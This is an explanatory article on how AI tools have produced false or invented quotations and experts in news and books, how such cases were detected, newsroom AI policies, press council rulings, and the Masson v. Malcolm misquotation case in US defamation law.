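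An outside consultant then reviewed everything else the journalist had published since the start of the year. According to *Berlingske-journalist får komme tilbake på jobb* (Greger, 2026), the consultant found no more errors caused by breaking the AI rules, but did find small mistakes unrelated to AI in four other articles. On 26 June, about a month after the suspension, Berlingske announced that the journalist could return to work and apologised to its readers again.

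The clean result is good evidence that the journalist had not been inventing experts all year, since a consultant looking for nonexistent professors would probably have noticed more of them. It is weaker evidence about the other staff who had access to the tool, because the review covered only one person's articles. The review began because another newspaper had tried to look up three names.

### Wyoming, Mediahuis and *The Future of Truth*

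An earlier case shows how convincing false quotations can be to the people quoted. In the summer of 2024, CJ Baker, a reporter at the Powell Tribune in Wyoming, noticed odd quotations in a neighbouring paper, the Cody Enterprise. Some were attributed to the state's governor, Mark Gordon. Another article, about a comedian leading a local parade, ended with an explanation that its structure put the most important information first, which read like a chatbot describing its own work.

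Baker asked the people quoted whether they had said these things, and several had not. The Enterprise's reporter, Aaron Pelczar, who was new to journalism, admitted using AI and resigned in August. Some of the people he had quoted told the Enterprise that the words sounded like something they might say, although they had never spoken to him.

In March 2026, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, its former editor, contained quotations that the people named had not said. Vandermeersch held a post concerned with journalism and society at Mediahuis, a European newspaper group, and had earlier run its Irish business, so inexperience can't explain the false quotations. He acknowledged that he had relied on AI summaries without checking them properly, and Mediahuis suspended him.

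Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality*, which went through far more editing than most news articles, came out in May 2026. Five days later, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at the New York Times, phoned Rosenbaum. Mullin had been asking about the source of a remark attributed to an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Times published its story about invented quotations in the book two days after the call and less than three weeks after correcting its own Poilievre article.

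In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 quotations in his own book that did not hold up under scrutiny. One credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with something she never said. He thinks AI tools "fixed" some quotations during editing, and doesn't describe all 26 as pure invention. If he is right about the editing, some began as real quotations and were altered later, so checking them when they first entered the manuscript would not have been enough.

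Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and disclosed this in the acknowledgements. The book had more than 400 citations and went through five editorial rounds with over 4,000 tracked changes. He says editors caught obvious errors, such as dead links, but missed some that read smoothly. After the Times story, hosts cancelled events and one podcast dropped a recorded interview. He has since prepared a new edition and checked Swisher's quotation with her by text message.

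Rosenbaum also asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth, and printed the answer in the same essay in quotation marks, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The chatbot may well have produced those words, but a reader could easily mistake them for a statement by the company.

In the most recent case, Norway's press council ruled against the online newspaper Nettavisen for publishing a quotation that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Anja Bakken Riise, a former head of the environmental organisation Framtiden i våre hender ("The Future in Our Hands"). The Swedish trade magazine Journalisten reported the ruling on 2 November 2026 in *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat*. Riise is a real person with a public record on environmental issues, so this case resembles Poilievre's more than that of Berlingske's missing professors.

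### Speakers who do not exist

When a newsroom misquotes a real person, it can look for what they actually said, as the Times did, and the person can read the article and complain, as Shambaugh did. Neither is possible when the speaker is invented. Readers are often misled less by the wording of the quotation than by the impression that a qualified person endorses it. If an article attributes a correct statement about water treatment to a nonexistent professor, readers still come away with the false belief that a professor said it.

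The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has found many people falsely presented in the news as its employees. In a June 2026 post that Techdirt republished, the EFF's Josh Richman named five: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. News-USA Today, a site that has no connection with USA Today, had quoted all five as EFF experts within two months. None of them worked at the EFF, and according to Richman, none of them existed.

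The EFF tried the contacts listed on the site and got no answer. The site then published another article on 9 June, this time quoting an EFF executive director called Jared Cohen, though the organisation has no executive director by that name.

The fictional speakers were presented as employees of the EFF, so readers could take the quotations for its official position. Richman complained that such false quotations damage the trust that the public and reputable media have in the EFF. He describes them as hallucinations, which is a reasonable inference from so many invented names in so short a time, but nobody outside the site has seen how it produces its articles. He objects to sites inventing words for the EFF "whether or not they're using AI".

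Fake experts can also reach newsrooms from outside. In September 2026, Waugh investigated "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" for Press Gazette in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* (Waugh, 2026). She had appeared in the media more than 30 times in the preceding months, in outlets including Forbes, Vice, Glamour and Tom's Guide, giving advice on subjects such as sunlight, home offices and retirement. Her profile described her as an art therapist from Cyprus and an expert in residence for Davincified, a website that sells paint-by-numbers kits.

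Waugh found no sign of a practice in Cyprus, and everything in her online profiles led back to Davincified. Press Gazette's analysis suggested that AI had generated her photograph and much of her output. She did not respond to requests to verify her identity. Qwoted, which connects journalists with experts, removed her after her details turned out to be false.

The reporters who quoted Nicolaou may have copied her comments perfectly. If so, comparing the article with the email would have shown no error, even though the person was fake. A real official who issues a statement drafted by a chatbot can still take responsibility for it, but Press Gazette could not find anyone who could take responsibility for Nicolaou's advice.

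Sometimes the reporter is invented, which leaves little reason to trust that the interviews took place. In 2025, Wired and Business Insider removed articles published under the name "Margaux Blanchard", supposedly a freelance journalist. Wired's article was about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft, and Press Gazette could not trace a wedding officiant quoted in it.

According to Tobitt, payment details that did not match the name, rather than fact-checking, exposed Blanchard at Wired, and the Mississippi Free Press, a non-profit news outlet, caught a fake columnist in much the same way in 2026. The columnist had not seemed suspicious until the invoice arrived. An editor at The Local, an online magazine in Toronto, became suspicious earlier, at the pitch. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how Nicholas Hune-Brown looked into the writer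 and found a freelancer who had placed fake stories with major newsrooms.

Two cases from September 2026 involve false bylines but, as far as is known, no false quotations. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, reported that the new owner of the site Space Daily had created a nonexistent engineer to sign its articles. Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI*, reported that a journalist had accused Cleveland.com of putting her name on an AI article without her knowledge. A byline, like a quotation, tells readers whose words they are reading. If her accusation is right, the site credited her with a whole article she had not written.

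### How the cases came to light

The table covers the cases where both the type of failure and how it was discovered are reasonably clear. "AI use" gives the writer's or publisher's explanation unless otherwise noted.

| Case | Type of failure | AI use | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cody Enterprise, 2024 | Fabricated quotations from real people | Reporter used AI to write parts of stories | A reporter at a neighbouring paper |
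| "Margaux Blanchard", 2025 | Invented author; at least one untraceable speaker | Suspected AI-written articles | Wired, through payment details |
| Ars Technica, February 2026 | Fabricated quotations, possibly from a paraphrase | ChatGPT, after another tool failed to extract exact quotations | The person quoted |
| Vandermeersch, March 2026 | Quotations that the people named had not said | AI summaries used as a source | NRC, his former newspaper |
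| New York Times, April 2026 | Fabricated quotation, from a summary | A tool asked to find recent remarks | A reader |
| Berlingske, May 2026 | Spliced quotation from a report; fabricated quotation from a real researcher; two untraceable experts | Internal AI tool, used against the rules | A journalist at another newspaper |
| *The Future of Truth*, May 2026 | 26 quotations that failed checking, at least one of them fabricated | Research, summaries and language editing | A New York Times reporter |
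| News-USA Today, spring 2026 | Invented EFF staff | Suspected; the site has not explained | The EFF |
| "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", September 2026 | Invented expert | Photograph and text probably AI-generated, according to Press Gazette | Press Gazette |

Outsiders discovered the false quotations in every case except Blanchard's, partly because a false quotation that an editor removes before publication never becomes a public case.

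The published quotations somebody caught are also unlikely to be typical of those nobody has noticed. Iris could search Poilievre's speeches because politicians' speeches are easy to find, and Shambaugh knew what was on his own blog. If the Times had attributed the same invented sentence to a private phone call, only Poilievre and the reporter would have known it was false. Information's journalist could look up professors in university directories, but a quotation from "a resident" who gave only a first name offers very little to search for.

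The speaker also has to be willing to object. Cyca wonders about sources who don't want to speak up against one of the world's biggest newspapers, and about journalists who might want to work there one day. A flattering or dull quotation gives the speaker less reason to complain. The known cases therefore probably include too many quotations from public sources and too many that somebody disliked. They may also include too many from well-known publications, where more readers can notice an error and more reporters at other outlets want to write about it. The Maryland audit found AI-generated text more often at small newspapers, yet only one small paper appears in the table.

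The explanations in the third column are weaker evidence than the quotations themselves. Anyone can check a printed quotation against the speech, but the account of how the error happened usually comes from the person who made it or from their employer. A reporter who invented a quotation might find it convenient to blame a chatbot. Another might take a quotation from a chatbot and call it a slip in their notes, in which case it would not appear in the table.

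The most convincing false quotations are probably the least likely to be documented. Some of the people misquoted in Wyoming thought the words sounded like their own. If Baker had not contacted them, they might have read the article and assumed they had said the words and forgotten the conversation.

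## How do newsrooms and press councils treat a false quotation?

The Associated Press and Reuters, two of the biggest international news agencies, both forbid invented quotations but disagree about how much a reporter may tidy a real one.

### What may change inside the quotation marks

The Associated Press (2024) forbids any alteration to a quotation, even to correct grammar. If a mayor told a council meeting, "The county don't have the money," an AP reporter would have to print "don't" or paraphrase. The agency also tells its reporters to leave out remarks that are too unclear to paraphrase accurately.

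Reuters is a little looser. In its *Standards & Values*, the agency calls quotations "sacrosanct" and lets reporters delete only a redundant word or clause. In the next paragraph, it says that correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", but rewording a whole phrase is not. These instructions are not quite consistent, so a Reuters reporter could probably defend either keeping a speaker's "don't" or correcting it to "doesn't". According to the Canadian Journalism Foundation, The Canadian Press would correct such a slip if it was obvious and needlessly embarrassing.

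*Verbatim* (Falquet, 2006), an article in the American Journalism Review, reports that editors disagree about how far a quotation may be cleaned up. Craig Whitney, an assistant managing editor at the New York Times, said the paper's rule was that the words inside quotation marks should be what the speaker actually said, though "gonna" could become "going to". He preferred to paraphrase dialect or bad grammar unless the language itself mattered to the story. Other editors were stricter or more lenient. Randell Beck, who ran a newspaper in South Dakota, wanted no cleaning up at all because any other limit is hard to enforce. David Dixon, at a paper in Kentucky, would clean up a quotation from a passer-by stopped in the street, but not one from a school superintendent.

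These editors disagree only about small repairs to quotations. None of their rules would let a reporter replace nearly every phrase with a synonym, as Perplexity did in its answer about the Birmingham strike, so "everyone cleans up quotes" is a poor defence of a chatbot's version.

The AP and Reuters agree more closely on omissions. The AP wants ellipses to be rare and never to change the meaning. Reuters allows cuts on much the same condition, although its rule on quotations does not mention marking them. Berlingske's version of the Danish economists' sentence breaks both rules because it omits the phrase about uncertainty.

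Neither agency allows reporters to reorder a speaker's sentences. Maureen Dowd, a New York Times columnist, did so in August 2013 when she quoted Chirlane McCray, whose husband, Bill de Blasio, was running for mayor of New York. McCray had said that a rival candidate, Christine Quinn, was not speaking to the concerns of women who had young children or needed paid sick days. She added that Quinn was not accessible, or the kind of person you could talk to about those things. Dowd's quotation began with the second point and inserted the examples from the first. *Journalistic quotation accuracy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, sets a transcript of the recording beside the printed version. The Times replaced the quotation with McCray's much longer answer and ran a correction.

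The AP asks its staff to translate quotations faithfully and, where appropriate, to mention the language spoken. Reuters prefers idiomatic translation to "pedantic literalness", provided the tone matches the original. It also warns against translating a quotation back into its original language. If a French politician talks to an American newspaper, a French version made from the printed English will almost certainly be wrong, so Reuters advises using fewer quotations and more reported speech. A chatbot that answers in French from English-language coverage can translate quotations back in the same way without the reporter noticing.

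Broadcasters can't correct a speaker's grammar on tape, but they can edit the recording. Howard Berkes of NPR, the American public radio network, told Falquet about interviewing a cannery executive whose speech showed the effects of Parkinson's disease. Berkes offered to edit out the stuttering, and the man seemed grateful. The AP would not allow that. Within a newsmaker's soundbite, its staff may only shorten overly long pauses, and they need a manager's permission. Producers at PBS, the American public television network, have more freedom. According to the memo *Handle Quotations with Care*, their edited material must remain "faithful in tone and substance" to what occurred.

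### What reporters may ask of an AI tool

All these rules assume that the reporter has the speaker's real words and is deciding what to do with them. Rules for AI tools have to work for a reporter who wrongly believes a quotation is real.

When Ars Technica retracted its article about Scott Shambaugh, it explained that its original policy did not permit AI-generated material unless staff labelled it clearly and presented it as a demonstration. But Benj Edwards, by his own account, thought the words in his notes were Shambaugh's, so he had no reason to think the rule applied to them.

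The site has since updated its guidelines, which Tobitt quotes. Staff must not use AI tools to "generate, extract, or summarise material" that they then attribute to a named source. The ban covers direct quotations, paraphrases and descriptions of someone's views. Anything attributed to a source must come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents.

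The new rule applies from the moment a reporter opens the tool, when they still know what they are asking for. It is so broad that, read literally, it forbids even software that can only copy exact passages, which would remove one of the safer ways to find a quotation. Its effect on automatic transcription is unclear, because reporters may work from transcripts, but a speech recognition system generates the text of an automatic one.

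The BBC already had a similar rule. In January 2025, it told staff not to use generative AI for factual research or news stories, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. That rule would have barred a reporter from asking a chatbot for Pierre Poilievre's recent remarks. The new edition of the BBC's general editorial guidelines, which took effect on 1 September 2025, put more emphasis on AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*.

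The New York Times seems to have stricter rules for freelancers than for staff. After the Poilievre incident, its standards editor, Susan Wessling, sent all freelancers what she called a periodic reminder, which the journalist Karyn Pugliese published in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Freelancers may not submit anything that a generative AI tool has produced, modified or enhanced, or enter their drafts or other material for Times assignments into such tools. The few uses Wessling allows include high-level brainstorming without that material and, with written approval, reporting on the tools themselves.

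Pugliese concludes that freelancers now face the same restrictions as staff. That is hard to reconcile with the editors' note on Poilievre, which Willison reproduced. In the note, the Times faulted its bureau chief for not checking the AI tool's output but did not object to her using the tool.

Other newsrooms differ widely:

- The Financial Times, by default, bars generative AI from writing article text, with exceptions that need approval.
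- Crikey, an Australian news site, prohibits AI altogether. It removed four articles by a contributor who said she had used ChatGPT for proofreading, subheadings and some better phrasings.
- Berlingske allows AI for research and summaries, but not for producing articles directly.
- ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, treats AI-generated material as unverified and requires staff to review it.
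- Tagesspiegel, a Berlin newspaper, described AI as a tool that may simplify some steps but may not take over the core of its work. It was responding to a scandal over undisclosed AI use, which DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) covered.

A rule like ProPublica's depends on somebody doing the check, which nobody did at the Times or Ars Technica. A ban works only if people know about it and obey it. Crikey's editor admitted that nobody had sent the contributor the guidelines before she submitted her article, and Berlingske's journalist broke an existing rule. There seems to be no good evidence yet on which approach leads to fewer published false quotations.

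### Correction, editors' note or retraction

A newsroom that publishes a false quotation should correct it openly, because it is a factual error about what somebody said, even if the speaker doesn't mind it. A silent fix is reasonable only for something like a misplaced comma. The AP bans silent fixes for factual errors. Its staff must label every correction as a correction and avoid euphemisms such as "recasts", "fixes" and "clarifies". If the AP deletes an inaccurate social media post, it must also post a note acknowledging the deletion. Reuters promises to correct errors promptly, clearly and comprehensively.

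Others have been less open. In January 2025, the Dutch edition of Harper's Bazaar took down a list of books after a listed author complained that it misdescribed his plot. The magazine corrected the list and put it back without answering his questions about AI, and admitted using AI only when a news organisation asked. Peter Vandermeersch realised late in 2025 that two of his posts contained AI-generated quotations, but left them uncorrected until NRC investigated. NRC's reporter found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 posts.

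A correction suits an error that an editor can state and fix in a sentence or two. The Times said only that Dowd's column had "incorrectly quoted" McCray, and gave the full answer. An editors' note also explains what went wrong in making the article, which readers need to know if the same fault could have affected the rest of the article or other articles. The note on Poilievre explained the cause of the error. A correction saying only that the paper had misquoted him would have been true but would have left out the cause.

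Retraction is for an article that the editors no longer stand behind. Ars Technica could have replaced the false quotations with sentences from Shambaugh's blog, much as the Times replaced Poilievre's, but it withdrew the whole article. According to the notice in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026), the site removed it at 4:22 p.m. on Friday 13 February, less than two hours after publication, which settles the disagreement over the date. Several quotations were false, the person misquoted was the subject of the story, and the site had broken its own AI policy. Those are good reasons to retract, but readers lose the accurate parts of the article too, and they can no longer see for themselves what was wrong with it.

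In 2025, the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed an article by a freelancer, Victoria Goldiee, because of disputed quotations. The journal's editor, Joshua King, concluded that the quotations were probably fabricated and apologised to the people quoted.

| Case | Problem | Remedy | What happened to the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dowd's column, 2013 | Spliced quotation | Correction | The Times substituted the full answer |
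| Law Society of Scotland's journal, 2025 | Disputed quotations, probably fabricated | Removal and public apology | The journal took it down |
| Ars Technica, 2026 | Fabricated quotations | Retraction | The site withdrew it |
| New York Times on Poilievre, 2026 | Fabricated quotation, from an AI summary | Editors' note | The paper substituted a real quotation |
| Berlingske, 2026 | False quotations and untraceable experts | Correction and partial removal | The paper cut seven paragraphs and corrected two quotations |

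The remedies in the table roughly match how much of each article depended on the false material. That pattern doesn't hold across the industry, because outlets also use these remedies to enforce their AI rules. In August 2026, the Financial Times learned that a Harvard professor had used AI to condense a column. The newspaper left the column online with a note at the top. Crikey removed its contributor's articles for what sounds like lighter AI use. Neither case involved a false quotation. The Washington Sun updated some articles that had improperly used AI and removed others, replacing at least one with an editor's note, according to Editor and Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* (2026).

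### Is it a mistake or a fabrication?

Journalists also disagree about what to call these episodes. Edwards said he had "unintentionally made a serious journalistic error". The Times took a similar view of its own reporter's failure to check. Ken Fisher, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief, called the quotations in Edwards's article "fabricated" and put the word in the retraction's headline.

People who call a false AI quotation a mistake can point out that newsrooms have long used "fabrication" for reporters who knowingly make things up. Editors can't trust anything such a reporter has written. A reporter who trusted a bad tool has shown poor judgement, which an editor may be able to fix. The reviews at Ars Technica and Berlingske give this argument some support, since neither found further AI errors. Using "fabrication" for both kinds of reporter would make the word less useful to an editor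 deciding whom to keep.

Careless quotation is also much older than chatbots. Mark Liberman, a linguist who has criticised newspaper quotations for years, compared coverage of a speech Mitt Romney gave in Iowa. No two journalists quoted Romney the same way, and none quoted him accurately. Liberman thought Dowd had done what reporters do every day, assembling fragments from notes and memory into a sentence that expresses what they think the speaker meant. He didn't believe her explanation that noise in a coffee shop had spoiled her tape recording, because noise can't reverse the order of two remarks. Even so, in Language Log's *Approximate quotations*, he insisted that he did not regard all carelessness as deceit and that most such quotations were "innocent enough". His one serious worry was that tolerating carelessness makes deceit harder to police.

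Fisher's choice of word reflects the reader's point of view. Readers of Ars Technica were left with a false belief about what Shambaugh had written, and Edwards's fever did not change that. Fisher could say this without accusing anyone of lying, and MediaPost noted that he did not blame any member of staff. Vandermeersch was just as hard on himself. He admitted putting words into people's mouths that he should have presented as paraphrases, and wrote that this "was not just careless—it was wrong".

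Reporters who put words in quotation marks are telling readers that they have good grounds for believing the speaker used those words. A reporter who pastes in a chatbot's sentence unchecked doesn't have those grounds, and so misleads readers about the reporting even if the sentence turns out to be right. Reporters often quote from agency copy without having heard the speaker, but somebody at the agency heard the speaker or read the statement and can answer for the wording, which nobody can do for a sentence that a chatbot generated.

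Much of the disagreement goes away if "fabricated" describes the words and "mistake" describes what the reporter did, because the same quotation can then be both. The AP's standards contain rules of both kinds. Its journalists promise not to "knowingly" introduce false information, which concerns their state of mind. The rules that they must quote accurately and fabricate nothing do not mention intent. Discipline then depends on how serious the breach is.

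Newsrooms have not been consistent about how much blame a reporter deserves for failing to check. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards, while Berlingske took its journalist back. In March 2026, the Times ended its relationship with a freelance reviewer whose AI tool had slipped passages from a Guardian review into his draft. In its note, the Times called this "a clear violation of The Times's standards". The text that Willison and Tobitt quote from its 1 May note on Poilievre contains no such phrase. Copying another critic's work is a different offence from misquoting a politician, but in both cases a writer had failed to check what a tool put into an article.

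The writer's knowledge matters most after publication. Vandermeersch may have trusted his AI summaries when he wrote from them, but once he had noticed the false quotations in two posts, he could no longer call leaving them there an honest mistake.

### How press councils decide

The United States has no national press council, so the editors of the Times and Ars Technica had to judge their own cases. In Britain, most of the press has agreed to let an outside body rule on its accuracy.

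IPSO applies the Editors' Code to AI-assisted articles exactly as it does to others. Its standards policy officer, Steigenberger, says this in the blog post *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* and adds that the publisher is always responsible. The two main duties in the Code's accuracy clause are to take care and to correct significant inaccuracies. Steigenberger counts misleading attribution under the duty to take care and a fair opportunity to reply, where appropriate, under the duty to correct.

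If a newspaper printed a chatbot's invented quotation of the mayor thanking the pool's volunteers, it would have trouble with the first part, because nobody had checked the words against a recording. The second part would depend on how the paper used the quotation. At the end of a long report on the council's budget, it would change very little. In a headline on a story about whether the mayor had dropped her plan to close the pool, it could mislead readers about the main point, and IPSO would be much more likely to require a correction. Whether the reporter meant to deceive anyone would not matter in either case.

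IPSO does not appear to have published a ruling on a quotation that a chatbot invented. Its ruling against the Daily Telegraph over the "gipsy camp" headline shows that it will examine whether anyone said the words a newspaper puts in quotation marks. Norway's press council has ruled on an AI-invented quotation, finding against Nettavisen over words attributed to Anja Bakken Riise.

Germany's press council, the Deutscher Presserat, has ruled on several AI cases. The best known concerns Michael Schumacher, the racing driver, who has stayed out of public view since a severe skiing accident in 2013. In 2023 the weekly magazine Die Aktuelle announced his "first interview" on its cover and told readers that he was answering questions for the first time since the accident. It disclosed only in the last third of the article that the answers came from an AI tool. Despite this disclosure, the council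 issued a reprimand, its most serious sanction, for a grave breach of the duty of truthfulness in section 1 of its code. The magazine's publisher, Funke, dismissed the editor and called the article "tasteless and misleading", according to The Daily Beast's *German Magazine Editor Fired Over AI-Generated Michael Schumacher Interview*.

A second reprimand went to the German edition of Business Insider in March 2026. The site had published a first-person account, written by an AI under a woman's name, of how working from home with a small child had been fulfilling but lonely. The editors later deleted it. In *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the Deutscher Presserat described a serious breach of the duty of care in section 2. As with Berlingske's missing professors, no real person had been misquoted.

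The Deutscher Presserat can apply sections 1 and 2 to the same article, rather than reserving section 1 for lies and section 2 for carelessness. In another case, it found that a publication had breached both sections by publishing a doctor's claim that she was seeing a new "turbo cancer" after Covid vaccinations. The editors had later run a separate article explaining that there was no evidence for the claim. The council decided that the original article needed that context too, and that the editors had also breached their duty to correct under section 3. An outlet that corrects a false quotation in a new article but leaves the old one unchanged could face the same objection.

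None of these bodies asks whether an inaccuracy damaged anyone's reputation before finding a breach. When Germany's press council does mention reputation, it may be that of the press. In November 2025, the magazine Das Neue Blatt reported a "lightning divorce" between Prince Harry and Meghan, with many details and no sources. In Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026), the council cited only harm to the standing of the press.

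In an earlier case that did not concern a person, the Deutscher Presserat reprimanded the magazine Lisa for misleading readers (*Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden*, 2023). Lisa had used AI to produce a supplement of 99 pasta recipes, including the pictures of the finished dishes, and had failed to label the pictures as illustrations.

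## When does a false quotation become defamatory?

Press councils can find a breach even if nobody's reputation suffered, but American courts require harm to reputation for defamation. The courts are also more forgiving about what makes a quotation false, following the U.S. Supreme Court's June 1991 decision in Jeffrey Masson's case against the journalist Janet Malcolm.

### What Masson sued over

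Kurt Eissler, who headed the Sigmund Freud Archives, and Freud's daughter Anna hired Masson as the archives' projects director in 1980. He became disillusioned with Freudian psychology, gave a lecture on his own theories in 1981, and soon lost the job. Malcolm then taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him. The New Yorker published her profile in December 1983, and Knopf published it as a book the following year. A Boston Globe reviewer found that Masson came across as a "grandiose egotist", and said this impression came from his own words, not from Malcolm's.

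Masson complained in a letter to the New York Times Book Review. Malcolm replied that he had said everything she quoted, "almost word for word", and that the "almost" covered corrections of syntax. The tapes supported a number of the passages, which Masson then dropped from his case. He denied saying the words in the six that remained. Malcolm said that some conversations had taken place away from the tape recorder, and that she had typed up her notes and thrown away the handwritten originals.

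Two lower courts granted Malcolm summary judgment, meaning they ruled for her without a trial. In American law, a judge can do this if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. The judge must resolve disputes of fact in favour of the party who wants a trial, so the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that Masson was right about what he had and hadn't said, except where the tapes showed otherwise.

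### When altered words count as false

A false quotation can injure the speaker by attributing a false factual claim to them or, as in Justice Kennedy's Lennon example, by showing them in a bad light. Most of Masson's complaints were about how the quotations portrayed his character. In one passage, he seems to predict that his colleagues will call him the greatest analyst since Freud. Kennedy pointed out that a court did not need to determine how good an analyst Masson was, since the boast might have hurt him either way.

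Masson argued that a quotation is a deliberate falsehood if the writer knowingly changes anything beyond grammar and syntax, and that a public figure who proves such a change has proved actual malice.

Kennedy thought this would make ordinary journalism impossible, because interviewers have to reconstruct and tidy what people say, and might knowingly correct a name that the speaker mixed up. He saw no way for a judge or jury to distinguish tidying from other changes except by asking what the words would mean to a reasonable reader.

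Altered words therefore count as false only if the change "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". That meaning includes what a reader would infer from the speaker's manner, or from the fact that they said it at all. This applies the ordinary rule of substantial truth to quotations. A court asks whether the printed words would affect a reader's mind differently from the real ones, and Masson had to prove that they would.

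The appeals court had given writers more freedom by protecting any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. It took this idea from two earlier Supreme Court cases. In one, Time magazine had summarised an official report on police brutality without mentioning that the account came from an unproven complaint. In the other, a Consumer Reports reviewer had tried to describe how music sounded through a pair of loudspeakers.

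Kennedy rejected the comparison because those writers were describing something ambiguous in their own words. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the writer is not interpreting. If judges also protected interpretations inside quotation marks, he wrote, journalists could attribute to people statements they never made without fear of liability, and people in the news would become warier of talking to journalists.

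After *Masson*, a publisher that prints a chatbot's summary of someone's remarks in quotation marks can still argue that the summary means the same thing as the speaker's actual words. But it can't defend the quotation merely as one of several reasonable interpretations of those words.

### The six passages

The table compares what Malcolm printed with the closest thing on the tapes.

| Passage | In print | On tape | Could a jury find a material difference? |
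|---|---|---|---|
| "Intellectual gigolo" | Eissler and Anna Freud enjoyed his company in private, as they would an "intellectual gigolo" they wouldn't take out in public | They felt he was "a private asset but a public liability", and too junior for them to be seen with | Yes |
| "Sex, women, fun" | He would have made Freud's London house a centre of scholarship, but also "a place of sex, women, fun" | Freud's library was "priceless"; in another part of the interview, he and a fellow analyst were going to have great parties at the house and "pass women on to each other" | Yes, but a closer question |
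| "It sounded better" | He took the middle name Moussaieff because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it", and it was partly a return to his roots | No |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | He tacked a "totally gratuitous" remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis onto his lecture for no reason he could name | The remark was "possibly, gratuitously offensive", but he made it because he believed it was true | Yes |
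| "Greatest analyst who ever lived" | Analysts will beg him to come back and call him the greatest after Freud | No analyst would say a word in favour of his book, and no other analyst shared his position | Yes |
| "He had the wrong man" | He refused to stay silent when told it was "the honorable thing to do" | He refused an appeal that also mentioned saving face and perhaps getting his job back | Yes |

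The passage about Masson's name is the only one that could not go to a jury. His grandfather had changed the family name from Moussaieff to Masson in France to hide that he was Jewish. Masson changed it back, but his wife at the time objected that nobody could spell it, so he settled for using it as a middle name. Malcolm reduced this to three words that make Masson sound a little vain. But Masson had said on tape that he just liked the name, and Kennedy found that Malcolm had conveyed the gist.

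Malcolm also shortened Masson's explanation of the lecture, and this changed its gist. On the tape, she asks why he included the offensive sentence, and he answers that it was true. In the published version, he says he doesn't know why. A scholar who insults his audience for no reason looks worse than one who tells them something unwelcome that he believes, and Justice Kennedy thought the difference could conceivably injure Masson's professional reputation.

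The last sentence of the "greatest analyst" passage, "Analysis stands or falls with me now", is on the tape. When Malcolm told Masson that this was a very grandiose thing to say, he replied that it had to do with the things he had discovered. Kennedy found nothing on the tapes with the substance of the rest of the passage, or its "arrogant and unprofessional tone", although a defender of the passage could say that it only exaggerated a boast Masson did make.

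Malcolm's cut to the "wrong man" quotation changed Masson's apparent motive. On tape he seems willing to go through a scandal to expose the archives, even though silence might have got him his job back.

The "gigolo" passage raises a different problem because it reports what other people supposedly thought of Masson. The appeals court concluded that it was not defamatory for this reason. Kennedy agreed that most readers would take it as Eissler's and Anna Freud's opinion. But he thought that admitting two respected senior colleagues see you as someone who trades intellectual integrity for gain could be at least as damaging as saying it about yourself.

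The appeals court had also reasoned that one more unflattering quotation would do little further harm to Masson, who had said so many other provocative things. This argument is known as the incremental harm doctrine. Kennedy noted that Masson denied saying the most provocative things in the book. He held that the First Amendment does not require the doctrine, but left each state free to adopt it.

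### White's dissent, and the trials

Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the majority had made a simple case complicated. Under the majority's rule, he wrote, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". A writer who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the person spoke them. The Court had to assume that Malcolm knew Masson had not spoken the words she attributed to him, and White considered that a knowing falsehood by any definition.

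White would have asked separately whether a jury could find the misquotation libellous, so not every misquoted person would win. If Masson had said that his mother spoiled him and Malcolm had printed "my parents", White would have dismissed the claim because the change would not make anyone think less of Masson. He suggested that interviewers who can't remember the exact words leave out the quotation marks.

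The majority replied that libel law exists to compensate people for damage to their reputation. If a change to a quotation does not alter its meaning, the speaker has suffered no such damage, and Kennedy saw no reason to call the words false. White accepted that there might be no damage, but thought this had nothing to do with whether the writer had lied.

White's view is closer to an editor's, and his argument about what quotation marks assert is stronger. In practice, the two approaches will usually lead to the same result, because a claim over a harmless misquotation fails under both. But White would have let a jury decide how much a misquotation mattered, whereas the majority lets a judge end a case by finding that the meaning hardly changed. In *Masson* itself, they reached different results on only one passage, "it sounded better". Even there, White would not have let Malcolm defeat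 the claim by denying actual malice.

The other five passages went back to the lower courts, and two juries heard the case. The first, in 1993, sided with Masson but could not agree on damages. Masson lost the retrial in 1994 because he had not proved recklessness, according to the Free Speech Center. A year later, Malcolm said she had found a lost notebook containing three of the disputed quotations.

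### Real words with a false meaning

*Masson* mostly concerned words that were not on the tapes, whereas every word quoted in *Price v. Stossel* was real. In a sermon, the wealthy televangelist Frederick Price played the role of a rich but unhappy man. "I live in a 25-room mansion," he said, then listed a yacht, a private jet, a helicopter and seven luxury cars. The American network ABC showed the clip in a report on preachers' lavish lives. According to Lexplug's summary of the case, the correspondent John Stossel introduced the clip by saying that Price "boasts", and ABC later broadcast a retraction and an apology.

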